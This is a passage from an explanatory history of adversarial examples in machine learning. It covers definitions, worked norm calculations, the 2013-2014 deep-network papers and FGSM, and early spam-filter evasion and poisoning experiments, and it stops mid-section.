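# The origins and precursors of adversarial examples in machine learning

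## What an adversarial example is and where people say it came from

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual case, a researcher changes a photograph's pixel values so slightly that people see the same picture, but an image-recognition program gives it a different label. Spammers also make adversarial examples when they misspell words that a filter associates with spam, or pad a message with words common in ordinary mail, so that the filter lets it through.

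Definitions differ on whether the alteration must be invisible to people. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) require only that the attacker can change the model's answer, "often with only minimal perturbation". The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. In *A decade of adversarial examples*, a survey of work on image recognition, Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025) add that people must be unable to see the change. A padded spam message meets only the first definition, so the choice of definition partly determines who came first. The broader definition is safer for a history because it leaves that question open.

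### Classifiers, boundaries and gradients

A classifier takes an input x, written as a list of numbers called features, such as pixel brightnesses or word counts, and returns a class. Many two-class classifiers compute a single number g(x), called the discriminant function, and compare it with a threshold. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a paper on malicious PDF files that first appeared in 2013, sets the threshold at zero, so a negative g(x) means "legitimate" and anything else means "malicious". The inputs where the answer changes, here those with g(x) = 0, form the decision boundary. This boundary is a line or curve when there are two features, and a higher-dimensional surface when there are thousands. A classifier with many classes computes a score for each and picks the highest, so its boundaries lie where the top two scores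 tie.

The simplest discriminant function is linear, g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where the weights w determine how much each feature counts. A neural network computes its output through layers of such weighted sums, each followed by a nonlinear function. To train one, a programmer picks a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, and searches for weights that make the total loss over the training data small. The search uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output to find how the loss changes with each weight.

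Nothing stops the chain rule at the weights. Hold them fixed, carry the calculation one step further back, and it gives the rate at which g changes with each input feature. The list of these rates is the input gradient, ∇g(x), and it points in the direction in input space along which g rises fastest. (One can equally take the input gradient of the loss.) For a linear classifier it is simply w, the same at every input. For a nonlinear one it varies from place to place. Biggio and colleagues write it out for a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units:

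∂g/∂xᵢ = g(x)(1 − g(x)) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(x)(1 − δₖ(x)) vₖᵢ

Here vₖᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit k, δₖ is that unit's output, and wₖ is its weight in the final sum. Anyone who can train the network by backpropagation can also compute this. This is partly why claims to have had the idea go back to the 1980s, when researchers were first training networks this way.

### When the attacker acts, and what the attacker knows

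Security researchers call the use of adversarial examples an evasion attack. The attacker changes an input so that an already trained classifier misclassifies it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data so that the learned model is wrong. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its participants, describes a poisoning attack on spam filters. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, the filter learns from it, and legitimate mail containing those words then lands in the spam folder.

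Poisoning also differs from evasion mathematically. In evasion, g is fixed and the attacker searches over inputs. A poisoner must work out what classifier each candidate change to the training data would produce, which nests one optimisation problem inside another and takes far more computation. Because of these differences, an early account of poisoning is weak evidence that its author had the idea of an adversarial example, even though early security papers often discuss both attacks together.

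Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In the white-box case, they have full knowledge of it and can compute the input gradient directly. Few real attackers know this much, but defenders learn the most from testing against the worst case. In the black-box case, attackers know little or nothing about the model's internals, and gray-box cases fall in between.

One way to attack a model without full knowledge of it is to train a stand-in, called a surrogate model. In Biggio and colleagues' version, the attacker collects data of the same kind as the original training set and, where possible, labels it with the target classifier's outputs. The attacker then builds adversarial examples against the surrogate and tries them on the target. Examples that also fool the target are said to transfer.

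The other is a query attack, which uses only a model or detector's outputs for inputs the attacker chooses. If the model returns a numerical score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input. If it returns only a label, the attacker has to search for the decision boundary by finding where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

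The term "black-box" can mislead, as Biggio and Roli point out, because an attacker has to know something about the system to choose the changes sensibly. Someone attacking an image classifier knows that the features are pixels, and someone attacking a program that recognises animals knows roughly what pictures it was trained on.

### Two ways to pose the problem

Most of the attacks in this history solve one of two optimisation problems, or an approximation to one. Write f(x) for the class that the model assigns to x, r for the perturbation, and t for a wrong class that the attacker has chosen. The minimum-distance attack is then:

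minimise the size of r, subject to f(x + r) = t

An attacker who will settle for any wrong class replaces the condition with f(x + r) ≠ f(x).

The maximum-confidence attack fixes a budget and asks for the most convincing error within it. Let x₀ be the original input, d a measure of distance, and d_max the most the attacker can afford to change. If g is high for malicious inputs, the attacker's problem is:

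minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Biggio and colleagues chose this version because a minimum-distance attack ends up barely across the boundary, where a defender can undo it by shifting the threshold a little. An attacker who could still change the input more would move it further past the boundary.

In a two-class model, if the nearest input on the other side of the boundary is at distance ρ, a maximum-confidence attack succeeds with a budget above ρ and fails with a budget below it. Exact solutions to the minimum-distance and maximum-confidence problems therefore agree on whether evasion is possible, but they give different altered inputs. According to Biggio and Roli, minimum-distance attacks suit studies of how sensitive a model is, while maximum-confidence attacks suit security tests, in which the tester raises the budget d_max step by step and plots how accuracy falls.

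But exact solutions are rare outside linear models. The usual method is gradient descent on the input, which computes ∇g, takes a small step in the opposite direction, moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step exceeded the budget, and repeats until g stops falling. When g is nonlinear, the search can stall on a flat stretch before it reaches the boundary. A better search might still have succeeded, which matters for older experiments in which a classifier appeared robust.

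### A worked example with two features

Take a toy spam filter with

g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 4

where x₁ and x₂ are the frequencies, per hundred words, of two words typical of spam. A message with x = (2, 1) scores 4 + 1 − 4 = 1, so the filter blocks it. The input gradient is (2, 1) everywhere: cutting the first word lowers the score twice as fast as cutting the second. To reach the boundary the spammer must bring g down by exactly 1.

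The size of the smallest perturbation that produces an adversarial example depends on the norm, the rule used to measure it. Three norms are standard. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all the features, L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and L-infinity is the largest absolute change to any one feature.

| Norm | Smallest r that reaches the boundary | Size of r | Altered message | Features changed |
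|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (−1/2, 0) | 0.5 | (1.5, 1) | only the first |
| L2 | (−2/5, −1/5) | 1/√5, about 0.45 | (1.6, 0.8) | both, in proportion to their weights |
| L-infinity | (−1/3, −1/3) | 1/3 | (5/3, 2/3) | both, by equal amounts |

Substituting each altered message into g gives 0. The filter still blocks messages that score exactly zero, so the spammer has to change each one slightly more.

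The pattern holds for any linear classifier. Under L1, the best change alters only the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the distance is g(x) divided by that absolute weight (here 1/2). Under L2, the best change follows the gradient, and the divisor is the gradient's length, √(2² + 1²) = √5. L-infinity counts only the largest change to any feature, so once one feature has moved by 1/3, the others can move as far without increasing the distance, and the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 2 + 1 = 3. Sizes measured in different norms are not comparable. The L-infinity solution has the smallest number in the table, but its L1 size is 2/3, which is larger than the L1 solution's 1/2.

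The choice of norm affects how an adversarial image looks. Biggio and Roli describe L2 and L-infinity attacks as slightly disturbing all the pixels, which the eye tends to miss, and L1 attacks as strongly changing a few pixels, which look like salt and pepper. A spammer who wants the message to stay readable has reason to use something like L1, changing few words and starting with those the filter weights most heavily.

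If the spammer instead has a budget of d_max = 1 and solves the maximum-confidence problem, the best message under L1 is (1, 1), with g = −1. Under L2 it is about (1.11, 0.55), with g = 1 − √5, or about −1.24, and under L-infinity it is (1, 0), with g = −2. If the filter's owner responds by lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.2, the filter catches every message in the table, even if each is nudged just past the old boundary, but still misses these three messages.

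A spammer who sees only "blocked" or "delivered" can still search for a delivered message close to the blocked one. Suppose a message at (0, 2) gets through. The spammer tries the midpoint between it and the blocked message, (1, 1.5), and the filter delivers it. The filter blocks the next try, (1.5, 1.25), which is halfway from there to the blocked message. Further halving closes in on (4/3, 4/3), where the line between the two original messages crosses the boundary. That point is about 0.75 from the blocked message in L2, while the nearest point on the boundary is about 0.45 away. To find the nearest point, the spammer needs more queries to learn which way the boundary tilts.

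Real tasks also restrict which changes are possible. Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker can often only add content to a malicious PDF file, not remove it. If the spammer could likewise only raise x₁ and x₂, every permitted change would increase g, so the attack would be impossible with any budget, even though the distance to the boundary would be the same as before.

### Five claimed origins

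People trace adversarial examples to several origins. One account starts with deep networks, meaning neural networks with many layers, because the name and the wave of research that took it up date from a 2013 paper which showed that tiny changes to an image could change such a network's answer. Another starts with computer security, and its strongest advocates, Biggio and Roli, say the field began in 2004 with attacks on spam filters. A third starts with statistics and optimisation, and rests on the minimax principle, which is to choose the model that does best in its worst case over a stated set of possible changes to the data. A fourth starts with signal processing. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) argue in *Fraternal Twins* that using queries to a detector to remove a digital watermark (a hidden pattern that marks a picture or recording as someone's property) with the least possible damage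 is the same problem as finding the smallest change that alters a model's answer. A fifth goes back to early neural network research, where Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, searched for inputs that would produce a chosen output. Linden (1992) recalled in *Re: Network Inversion*, posted to an internet discussion group, that this method easily generated "counterexamples" very near the class boundaries.

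Parts of all five accounts could be true together, since they concern different pieces of the idea. They disagree about what the deep-network papers added to the attacks and mathematics that other fields already had, and about whether the later researchers inherited the older ideas or found them again. Biggio and Roli write of work on deep networks "re-discovering well-known phenomena", and Quiring and colleagues think that the watermarking and machine-learning communities developed similar attacks without noticing each other. Vassilev and colleagues credit two groups with independently arriving, in 2013, at the use of gradients to build adversarial examples.

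## Deep networks as the origin, 2011 to 2015

The name "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posted online on 21 December 2013. Ian Goodfellow, one of its seven authors, recalls coining the term while he helped with the writing. He also gives the best argument for starting the history here. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he says that before 2013 image classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures that few researchers cared about one more. Once networks began to match people on several benchmarks, it was puzzling that a network could classify a photograph correctly but misclassify a copy that looked identical. Spam evading a filter had not been puzzling in the same way.

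Goodfellow does not claim that Szegedy and colleagues made the first gradient attack on a neural network. He describes the attack of Biggio and colleagues as concurrent work and notes that it came out earlier in 2013. In the slides of an earlier lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), he credits Biggio with fooling neural nets and Szegedy with fooling ImageNet classifiers "imperceptibly". ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the standard test of image recognition at the time. The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues therefore contributed the discovery that accurate image classifiers fail on changes nobody can see, and the experiments on how general the failure is.

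The case for 2013 as the origin is much stronger under a narrow definition of adversarial examples. Goodfellow says that he and his co-authors originally used the term only for small or imperceptible changes. He now prefers to count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however large the change, and his example is a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag. This broader definition includes padded spam, which is older than 2013.

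Few people dispute the paper's influence. In 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where the paper appeared, made it runner-up for a Test of Time award and credited it with having "helped spawn" research on attacks and defences (ICLR, 2024). Biggio and Roli agree that attention to the field surged in 2014, but they deny that the field began then.

### A result left in a drawer

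Szegedy told an interviewer from Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, that he discovered adversarial examples in 2011 and left them "in my drawer" for more than a year. He says he was too lazy to publish. He and his manager had talked about a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but they never wrote it. Then Zaremba proposed a joint paper that would collect various odd properties of networks. Other contributors dropped out because their material seemed too dull, and adversarial examples ended up filling most of the space. This explains the vague title, and also why the published paper opens with a different question, whether single units in a network's upper layers stand for recognisable things. (The authors found that random combinations of units were just as easy to interpret.)

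Szegedy's original aim is known only second-hand. *What are adversarial examples?* (Chadha, 2020) summarises a Stanford lecture, apparently Goodfellow's. By this account, Szegedy wanted to understand how a network classified images. He took a picture of one object and used the gradient to change it towards another class, presumably expecting visible features of the new object to appear. The network's answer changed with hardly any change to the picture, a result that would at first make anyone who tried it suspect a bug.

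Chadha's notes date the discovery to 2013, which contradicts Szegedy's recollection that he made it in 2011. Goodfellow's earliest written record of the work is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio, his doctoral supervisor, so the work was circulating privately a year before publication. Szegedy could not have seen the paper's best-known result in 2011, because the network in that experiment did not exist until 2012.

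### Searching for the nearest wrong answer

Szegedy and colleagues set up the minimum-distance attack for a chosen wrong class t, measured the perturbation in L2, and added one condition: every pixel value of x + r must lie between 0 and 1. This confines the search to a box and guarantees that the result is still a legal image. The condition on the class, f(x + r) = t, is the awkward one. A class label jumps from one value to another, so it has no slope for an optimiser to follow. The authors therefore replaced it with a penalty:

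minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, t), subject to the same box

Here the loss is the ordinary training loss, computed as if t were the right answer, and it falls smoothly as the network gives t a higher probability. The number c sets the weight of the penalty for changing the image.

A made-up case with one feature shows what c does. Suppose the loss is ln(1 + e^(4 − 10r)) and the class changes once r exceeds 0.4. The best r is about 0.26 with c = 8 and 0.36 with c = 6, both too small to change the class. With c = 5 it is exactly 0.4, on the boundary, and with c = 4 it is about 0.44, which changes the class. The attacker therefore tries one value of c after another (a line search) to close in on the largest that still produces class t. The paper specifies the minimum c, which appears to be a mistake, since a lower c lets the perturbation grow larger than necessary.

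This procedure would find the nearest adversarial example exactly if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss is not. The distances in the paper are therefore upper limits, and a better search might have found closer examples.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" uses an algorithm called L-BFGS to solve the penalty problem for each value of c. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Newton's method also uses the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes in each direction, so a single step can go most of the way to a minimum. But a full table of curvatures has one entry for every pair of variables. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its table would have nearly 23 billion entries. The BFGS method, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, estimates the curvature from how the gradient changes between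 steps. L-BFGS, the limited-memory version, keeps only the last few steps and never builds the table. The box-constrained version also keeps each pixel within its range. It is still slow, since every step needs at least one new gradient and the whole search starts again for each c.

### How small the changes were

The authors tried this on three kinds of network. The most important was AlexNet, which had greatly improved results on ImageNet in 2012. The second, which they call QuocNet, had about a billion weights and had learned its features from about ten million unlabelled YouTube images. They added a simple classifier on top to tell cars from everything else. The rest were small models for MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They report finding, for every network and every sample, an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

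For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. In its MNIST experiments, "Intriguing properties of neural networks" defines distortion as the square root of the average squared change per pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If the AlexNet figure is on the same scale, a typical pixel's brightness changed by less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in the printed examples an ostrich, and according to the paper these examples were chosen strictly at random.

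The MNIST models needed larger changes. In the table, weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training, and the autoencoder is a network that first learned to reconstruct digits and then supplied features to a classifier. Distortion is the average size of the change needed to reduce the model's accuracy on the training set to zero.

| Model | Test error before the attack | Average distortion |
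|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very heavy weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The linear model that resisted best also misclassified a fifth of ordinary digits, a large loss of accuracy. The lightly penalised linear model and the networks with hidden layers failed at almost the same level of distortion. Szegedy and colleagues wrote about deep networks, but their figures already suggest that depth was not the cause.

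The paper compares adversarial changes with random noise and shows that the direction of a change mattered far more than its size, so the errors were not just sensitivity to noise. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits hardly readable, but accuracy on them was still 51%. Accuracy was zero on the adversarial digits printed alongside, which had a distortion of about 0.06, roughly sixteen times smaller.

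### The same images fool other models

Szegedy and colleagues then fed the adversarial digits made for each MNIST model to all the others. The figures below are the percentages that each model got wrong.

| Made for | Linear, light | Linear, medium | Linear, heavy | 100-unit layers | 200-unit layers | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
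| Linear, medium | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, heavy | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| 100-unit layers | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 200-unit layers | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| (Gaussian noise, 0.1) | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The transfer is real, but weaker than it looks in the table. The heavily penalised linear model misclassified 21.2% of the training digits before any were distorted, so the entries of 21% to 25% in its column show almost no transfer. The medium linear model started at 10% error. The rows with the strongest transfer also belong to the models that needed the largest distortions. The columns for the networks with hidden layers give clearer evidence, because those networks made no errors on the undistorted training set or under Gaussian noise of 0.1. Digits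 made for the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit one 20.3% of the time, and the reverse happened 6.6% of the time.

All six models had trained on the same data, so they may have learned the same accidental patterns in it. To check, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two non-overlapping halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other, and this time they distorted test images. Digits distorted to fool one of the first two networks fooled the third only 5.9% of the time, against an ordinary test error of 2.1%. Scaling the same perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1 raised the rate to 43%, while Gaussian noise of that size gave an error rate of 2.7%. At the same distortion, the other pairings across the two halves gave rates from 22% to 50%.

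I think this split is the most original experiment in the paper. I doubt that a quirk of one training run or one training set could produce the result. Goodfellow credits the paper with the first observation of transfer, while Biggio and Roli credit the 2013 work on malicious PDF files with first showing that attacks carry over between learning algorithms.

### Trying to explain it

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" is weakest in its attempts at explanation. It gives upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. A layer has a Lipschitz bound of L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. For a layer that takes weighted sums and sets negative results to zero, L is at most the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional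 layers, which scan small filters across the image, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three layers after them.

The layer bounds multiply to about 790,000. The paper notes that these are upper bounds. The layers need not all stretch the same perturbation by the full amount, so a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. The paper suggested penalising the bounds during training because a small bound would prove that there are none. The calculation also doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer.

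They also suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the reals, so that nearly every image has one close by but nobody meets one by chance. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a more mundane explanation. Ten million training images are isolated points in a space with an enormous number of dimensions. Training rewards the network only for its answers at those points, not in the gaps around them, so on this view the network is doing what its designers asked of it. This seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why two networks trained on different points should fail in the same gaps.

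### The linear argument

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity.

Start with a linear model and an attacker who may change every input by at most ε. As with the toy spam filter under L-infinity, the most damaging choice is to change every input by the full ε, in whichever direction pushes the score the attacker's way. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by

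ε × m × n

The largest change to any one input remains ε however many inputs there are, while the effect on the score keeps growing with n.

Consider a colour image with 150,528 inputs, as before. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, each input contributes 0.00007, and together they shift the score by about 10.5. Many classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, under which a shift of 10.5 in one class's favour multiplies its odds against a rival by roughly 36,000.

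If the sign of each change is chosen at random instead, the perturbation is the same size under both L2 and L-infinity, but the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.00007, or about 0.03. The aligned perturbation is 388 times as effective, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. For an MNIST digit, with 784 pixels, the factor is 28. This roughly fits the noise comparison in the 2013 paper. If a distortion of 0.06 in the worst direction just reaches the boundary, random noise should need a standard deviation of around 1.7 for a typical draw to reach it, and about half the digits were still classified correctly at a standard deviation of 1.

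Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. The linear model responds to the one faint pattern that lines up with its weights, even when other patterns in the image are much stronger.

Deep networks are not linear, but "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make training easier. The popular rectified linear unit, for instance, passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Even with the curved sigmoid units of older networks, people tune the network to stay mostly on the straight middle part of the curve. If so, a perturbation designed for a linear model should also damage a deep one.

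### One step instead of a search

They tested this with an attack they named the fast gradient sign method. Let J be the loss the network was trained on, y the correct label, and sign the function that replaces each number with +1 or −1 (or 0 if it is zero). The adversarial example is

x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The attacker runs backpropagation once to get the input gradient, keeps only the signs, and takes a single step, without a line search or L-BFGS. For a linear two-class model such as logistic regression, the result is exactly the worst perturbation within the L-infinity budget. For a deep network it is an approximation, and the experiment tests how good the approximation is.

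On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network (a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums) misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1.

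An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white and about four times the distortion in the 2013 experiments, so the change is easy to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* defends it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are almost all either black or white, so a sensible classifier should tolerate such a change, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. On ImageNet, the method made GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, classify a panda as a gibbon with a tiny change of ε = 0.007. Goodfellow adds in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that this change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image. An ordinary image file would presumably have rounded it away, so the panda example shows more about how the network responds to its numerical input than about an attack someone could carry out with a picture.

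The method's speed mattered most for defence. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training and brought the test error of a small MNIST network below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone. But L-BFGS was too slow for them to do this at scale. With the new method, Goodfellow and colleagues could make fresh adversarial examples against the current network throughout training, weighting the loss on the clean and altered versions equally. The maxout network's error on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, as the linear argument predicts, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

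I would not read too much into the 17.9%, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and when the trained network did err, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The trained network also misclassified 19.6% of adversarial examples made for the original, undefended network, slightly more than of those made for the trained network itself. This is surprising, because an attacker with full knowledge of a model should do better than one working from a different model. One possible reason is what Goodfellow later called gradient masking, where a defence spoils the gradient that the attacker relies on but leaves the decision boundary insecure, though the gap here is too small to tell whether that happened.

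The error on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to about 0.78% with a larger network and a different stopping rule. In *Ian Goodfellow*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Goodfellow said that this improvement had been replicated several times on MNIST but not yet on other data sets or against stronger attacks.

The linear argument also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. If the direction of a perturbation matters but its exact end point does not, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and models with similar weights will share them. Models trained for the same task should have similar weights because learning generalises. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this by comparing the mistakes of a linear softmax classifier with those of a deep maxout network. When both misclassified an adversarial digit,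 they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is highly nonlinear and responds strongly only near stored centres, agreed with maxout 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. These results are decent support for the argument, though according to the paper, linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

They also tested two rival explanations. The first was that each network has its own peculiarities, and that averaging over many networks would remove their effect. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still got 91.1% of adversarial digits wrong. The second was that a model that learned what digits look like in general, instead of only how to tell them apart, would be harder to fool. When they attacked one such model, its error rate was 97.5%. The radial basis function network got 55.4% of adversarial digits wrong, but its average confidence in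 its mistakes was only 1.2%.

The linear argument is awkward for anyone who claims that the subject began with deep networks. It is the best early explanation to come out of the work on deep networks, yet it implies that there was never anything special about them. Goodfellow and colleagues call the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided", since linear models have the same weakness and, unlike deep ones, cannot learn to overcome it. In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, Karpathy used the input gradient to make linear image classifiers assign photographs to any class he chose. He too dates the attention to the topic from Szegedy and colleagues, but linear classifiers with many features, including spam filters, were in use long before 2013.

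### Pictures of nothing

In December 2014, the same month as the linear argument, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They looked for images that mean nothing to a person but that a network labels with near certainty, rather than starting from a picture that the network got right. Their main tool was an evolutionary search, which makes random variations on a set of images, keeps those that score highest for some class, and repeats. They also used gradient ascent. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017) describes two ways they encoded the images for the search, and reports that MNIST networks reached 99.99% confidence in such images within 50 generations.

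Goodfellow reasonably distinguishes these "fooling images" from adversarial examples. There is no original image and so no perturbation to measure, and the network's mistake is to classify them as digits or animals when they show neither. He and his co-authors also thought the evolutionary search was more elaborate than necessary. When they gave Gaussian noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, it assigned some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases. On CIFAR-10, they made fooling images for a chosen class by moving a noise image one step along the gradient. Each attempt succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class.

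They did not consider the problem new either. They wrote that Nguyen and colleagues had "re-popularized" the older idea of a rubbish class, which covers inputs that belong to none of a classifier's categories. The traditional remedy was to give the network an extra output for such inputs.

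## Spam filtering as the origin, 2004 to 2009

*Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, is the earliest work in adversarial machine learning that Biggio and Roli know of. Two more papers on beating spam filters followed in 2005. Biggio and Roli call the altered messages in these papers the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters, because a few well-chosen changes fooled the filter and left the message readable. In their view, the main misconception about the field is that it began in 2014, when deep networks brought it wide attention. They say it was well established before anyone attacked deep networks. Barreno and colleagues published a classification of attacks in 2006, and the machine-learning conference NIPS held a workshop on the subject in 2007.

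Spammers were altering messages to beat filters before 2004, and the people who wrote the filters knew how they did it. In January 2003, Graham-Cumming (2003) noted in *The Spammer's Compendium* that spammers had begun to respond to POPFile, his free filter, and to similar programs. That August, Graham (2003) wrote in *So Far, So Good* that there were only two ways past such a filter: add more words that it counts as good, or use fewer that it counts as bad. The case for dating the origin to 2004 therefore rests on the work of measuring this kind of evasion, finding the smallest changes that would get a message past a filter, and proving how much an attacker can learn from a filter's outputs.

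### How a filter adds up words

Most of the filters in these papers were naive Bayes classifiers. A naive Bayes filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent of one another within each class, which is the "naive" part. The odds that a message is spam are then the prior odds multiplied by one ratio for each word. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

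log odds of spam = log(P(spam)/P(legitimate)) + Σ log(P(word | spam)/P(word | legitimate))

Each term under the Σ is a word's weight, so this is a linear discriminant function. Here is a made-up filter with five words:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 8% | 1% | +2.08 |
| free | 20% | 5% | +1.39 |
| the | 60% | 60% | 0 |
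| attached | 2% | 10% | −1.61 |
| meeting | 1% | 8% | −2.08 |

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and the filter scores a message only on the words it contains and blocks any message scoring above zero. A message with "pills", "free" and "the" scores 3.47, which means odds of 32 to 1 that it is spam. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 1.39, and the filter still blocks the message. Adding "attached" as well lowers the score to −0.22, and the filter delivers the message, which still advertises the pills.

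### The first tests

In January 2004 John Graham-Cumming told the MIT Spam Conference about two attacks on his own filter. He describes them in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). In the first, he added random words to a short spam message without any feedback from the filter, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

In the second attack, which worked, he sent one user the same message 10,000 times, each time with different random words and a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when a mail program loads it. Each time a message got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). With this filter, he found a small set of words that would get a spam message past POPFile. In later terms, he had used a query attack to train a surrogate model. He considered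 the attack impractical, and mail programs can stop it by not loading remote images.

The words Graham-Cumming found were specific to the recipient. In *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a Python mailing list that February, someone asked why "Berkshire" and "Marriot" should help a message get through. Someone replied that Graham-Cumming had perhaps been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott, and that such personal associations were one reason personal filters are hard to beat. A filter that serves a whole company or mail provider lacks this protection, because one good list of words can get messages through to every user.

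Graham-Cumming called all such attacks "poisoning", but neither of these changed the target filter's training data, so both were evasion. In 2006 he tested true poisoning on a filter that retrained on its own classifications. He flooded it with spam messages, each containing one made-up eight-letter word, to dilute the weights of the real spam words. He needed 341,700 of these extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered.

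Later in 2004 Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried added words on two other filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes. They took a three-line advertisement for a spyware remover that both filters caught, and made 1,000 versions of it at each of several lengths. The added words came either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also answer "unsure", gave these verdicts:

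| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

The fairer figure for the number of common words needed to get past SpamBayes is 100, rather than the 50 given in Graham-Cumming's review, because with 50 the filter nearly always classified the message as unsure and never as legitimate. When Wittel and Wu added the original advertisement to the training data, the figure fell only from 943 to 735. The test used only one advertisement, and Graham-Cumming reports the criticism that the messages had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily.

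### The cheapest disguise, and a reply to it

Dalvi and colleagues treated the contest as a game between a spammer and a filter's owner. In their experiments, the spammer earned 20 points for every spam message delivered and lost points for every change to it, such as 1 point for each added word. The owner earned 1 point for each correct verdict, lost 1 for each spam message let through, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked.

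These payoffs set the filter's threshold, and a larger penalty for blocking real mail raises it, which makes evasion easier. With a penalty of 10, the owner should block a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. In the toy filter, adding "meeting" alone lowers the odds that the pills message is spam to 4 to 1, so at this threshold the spammer needs one extra word instead of two.

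The spammer's problem is then:

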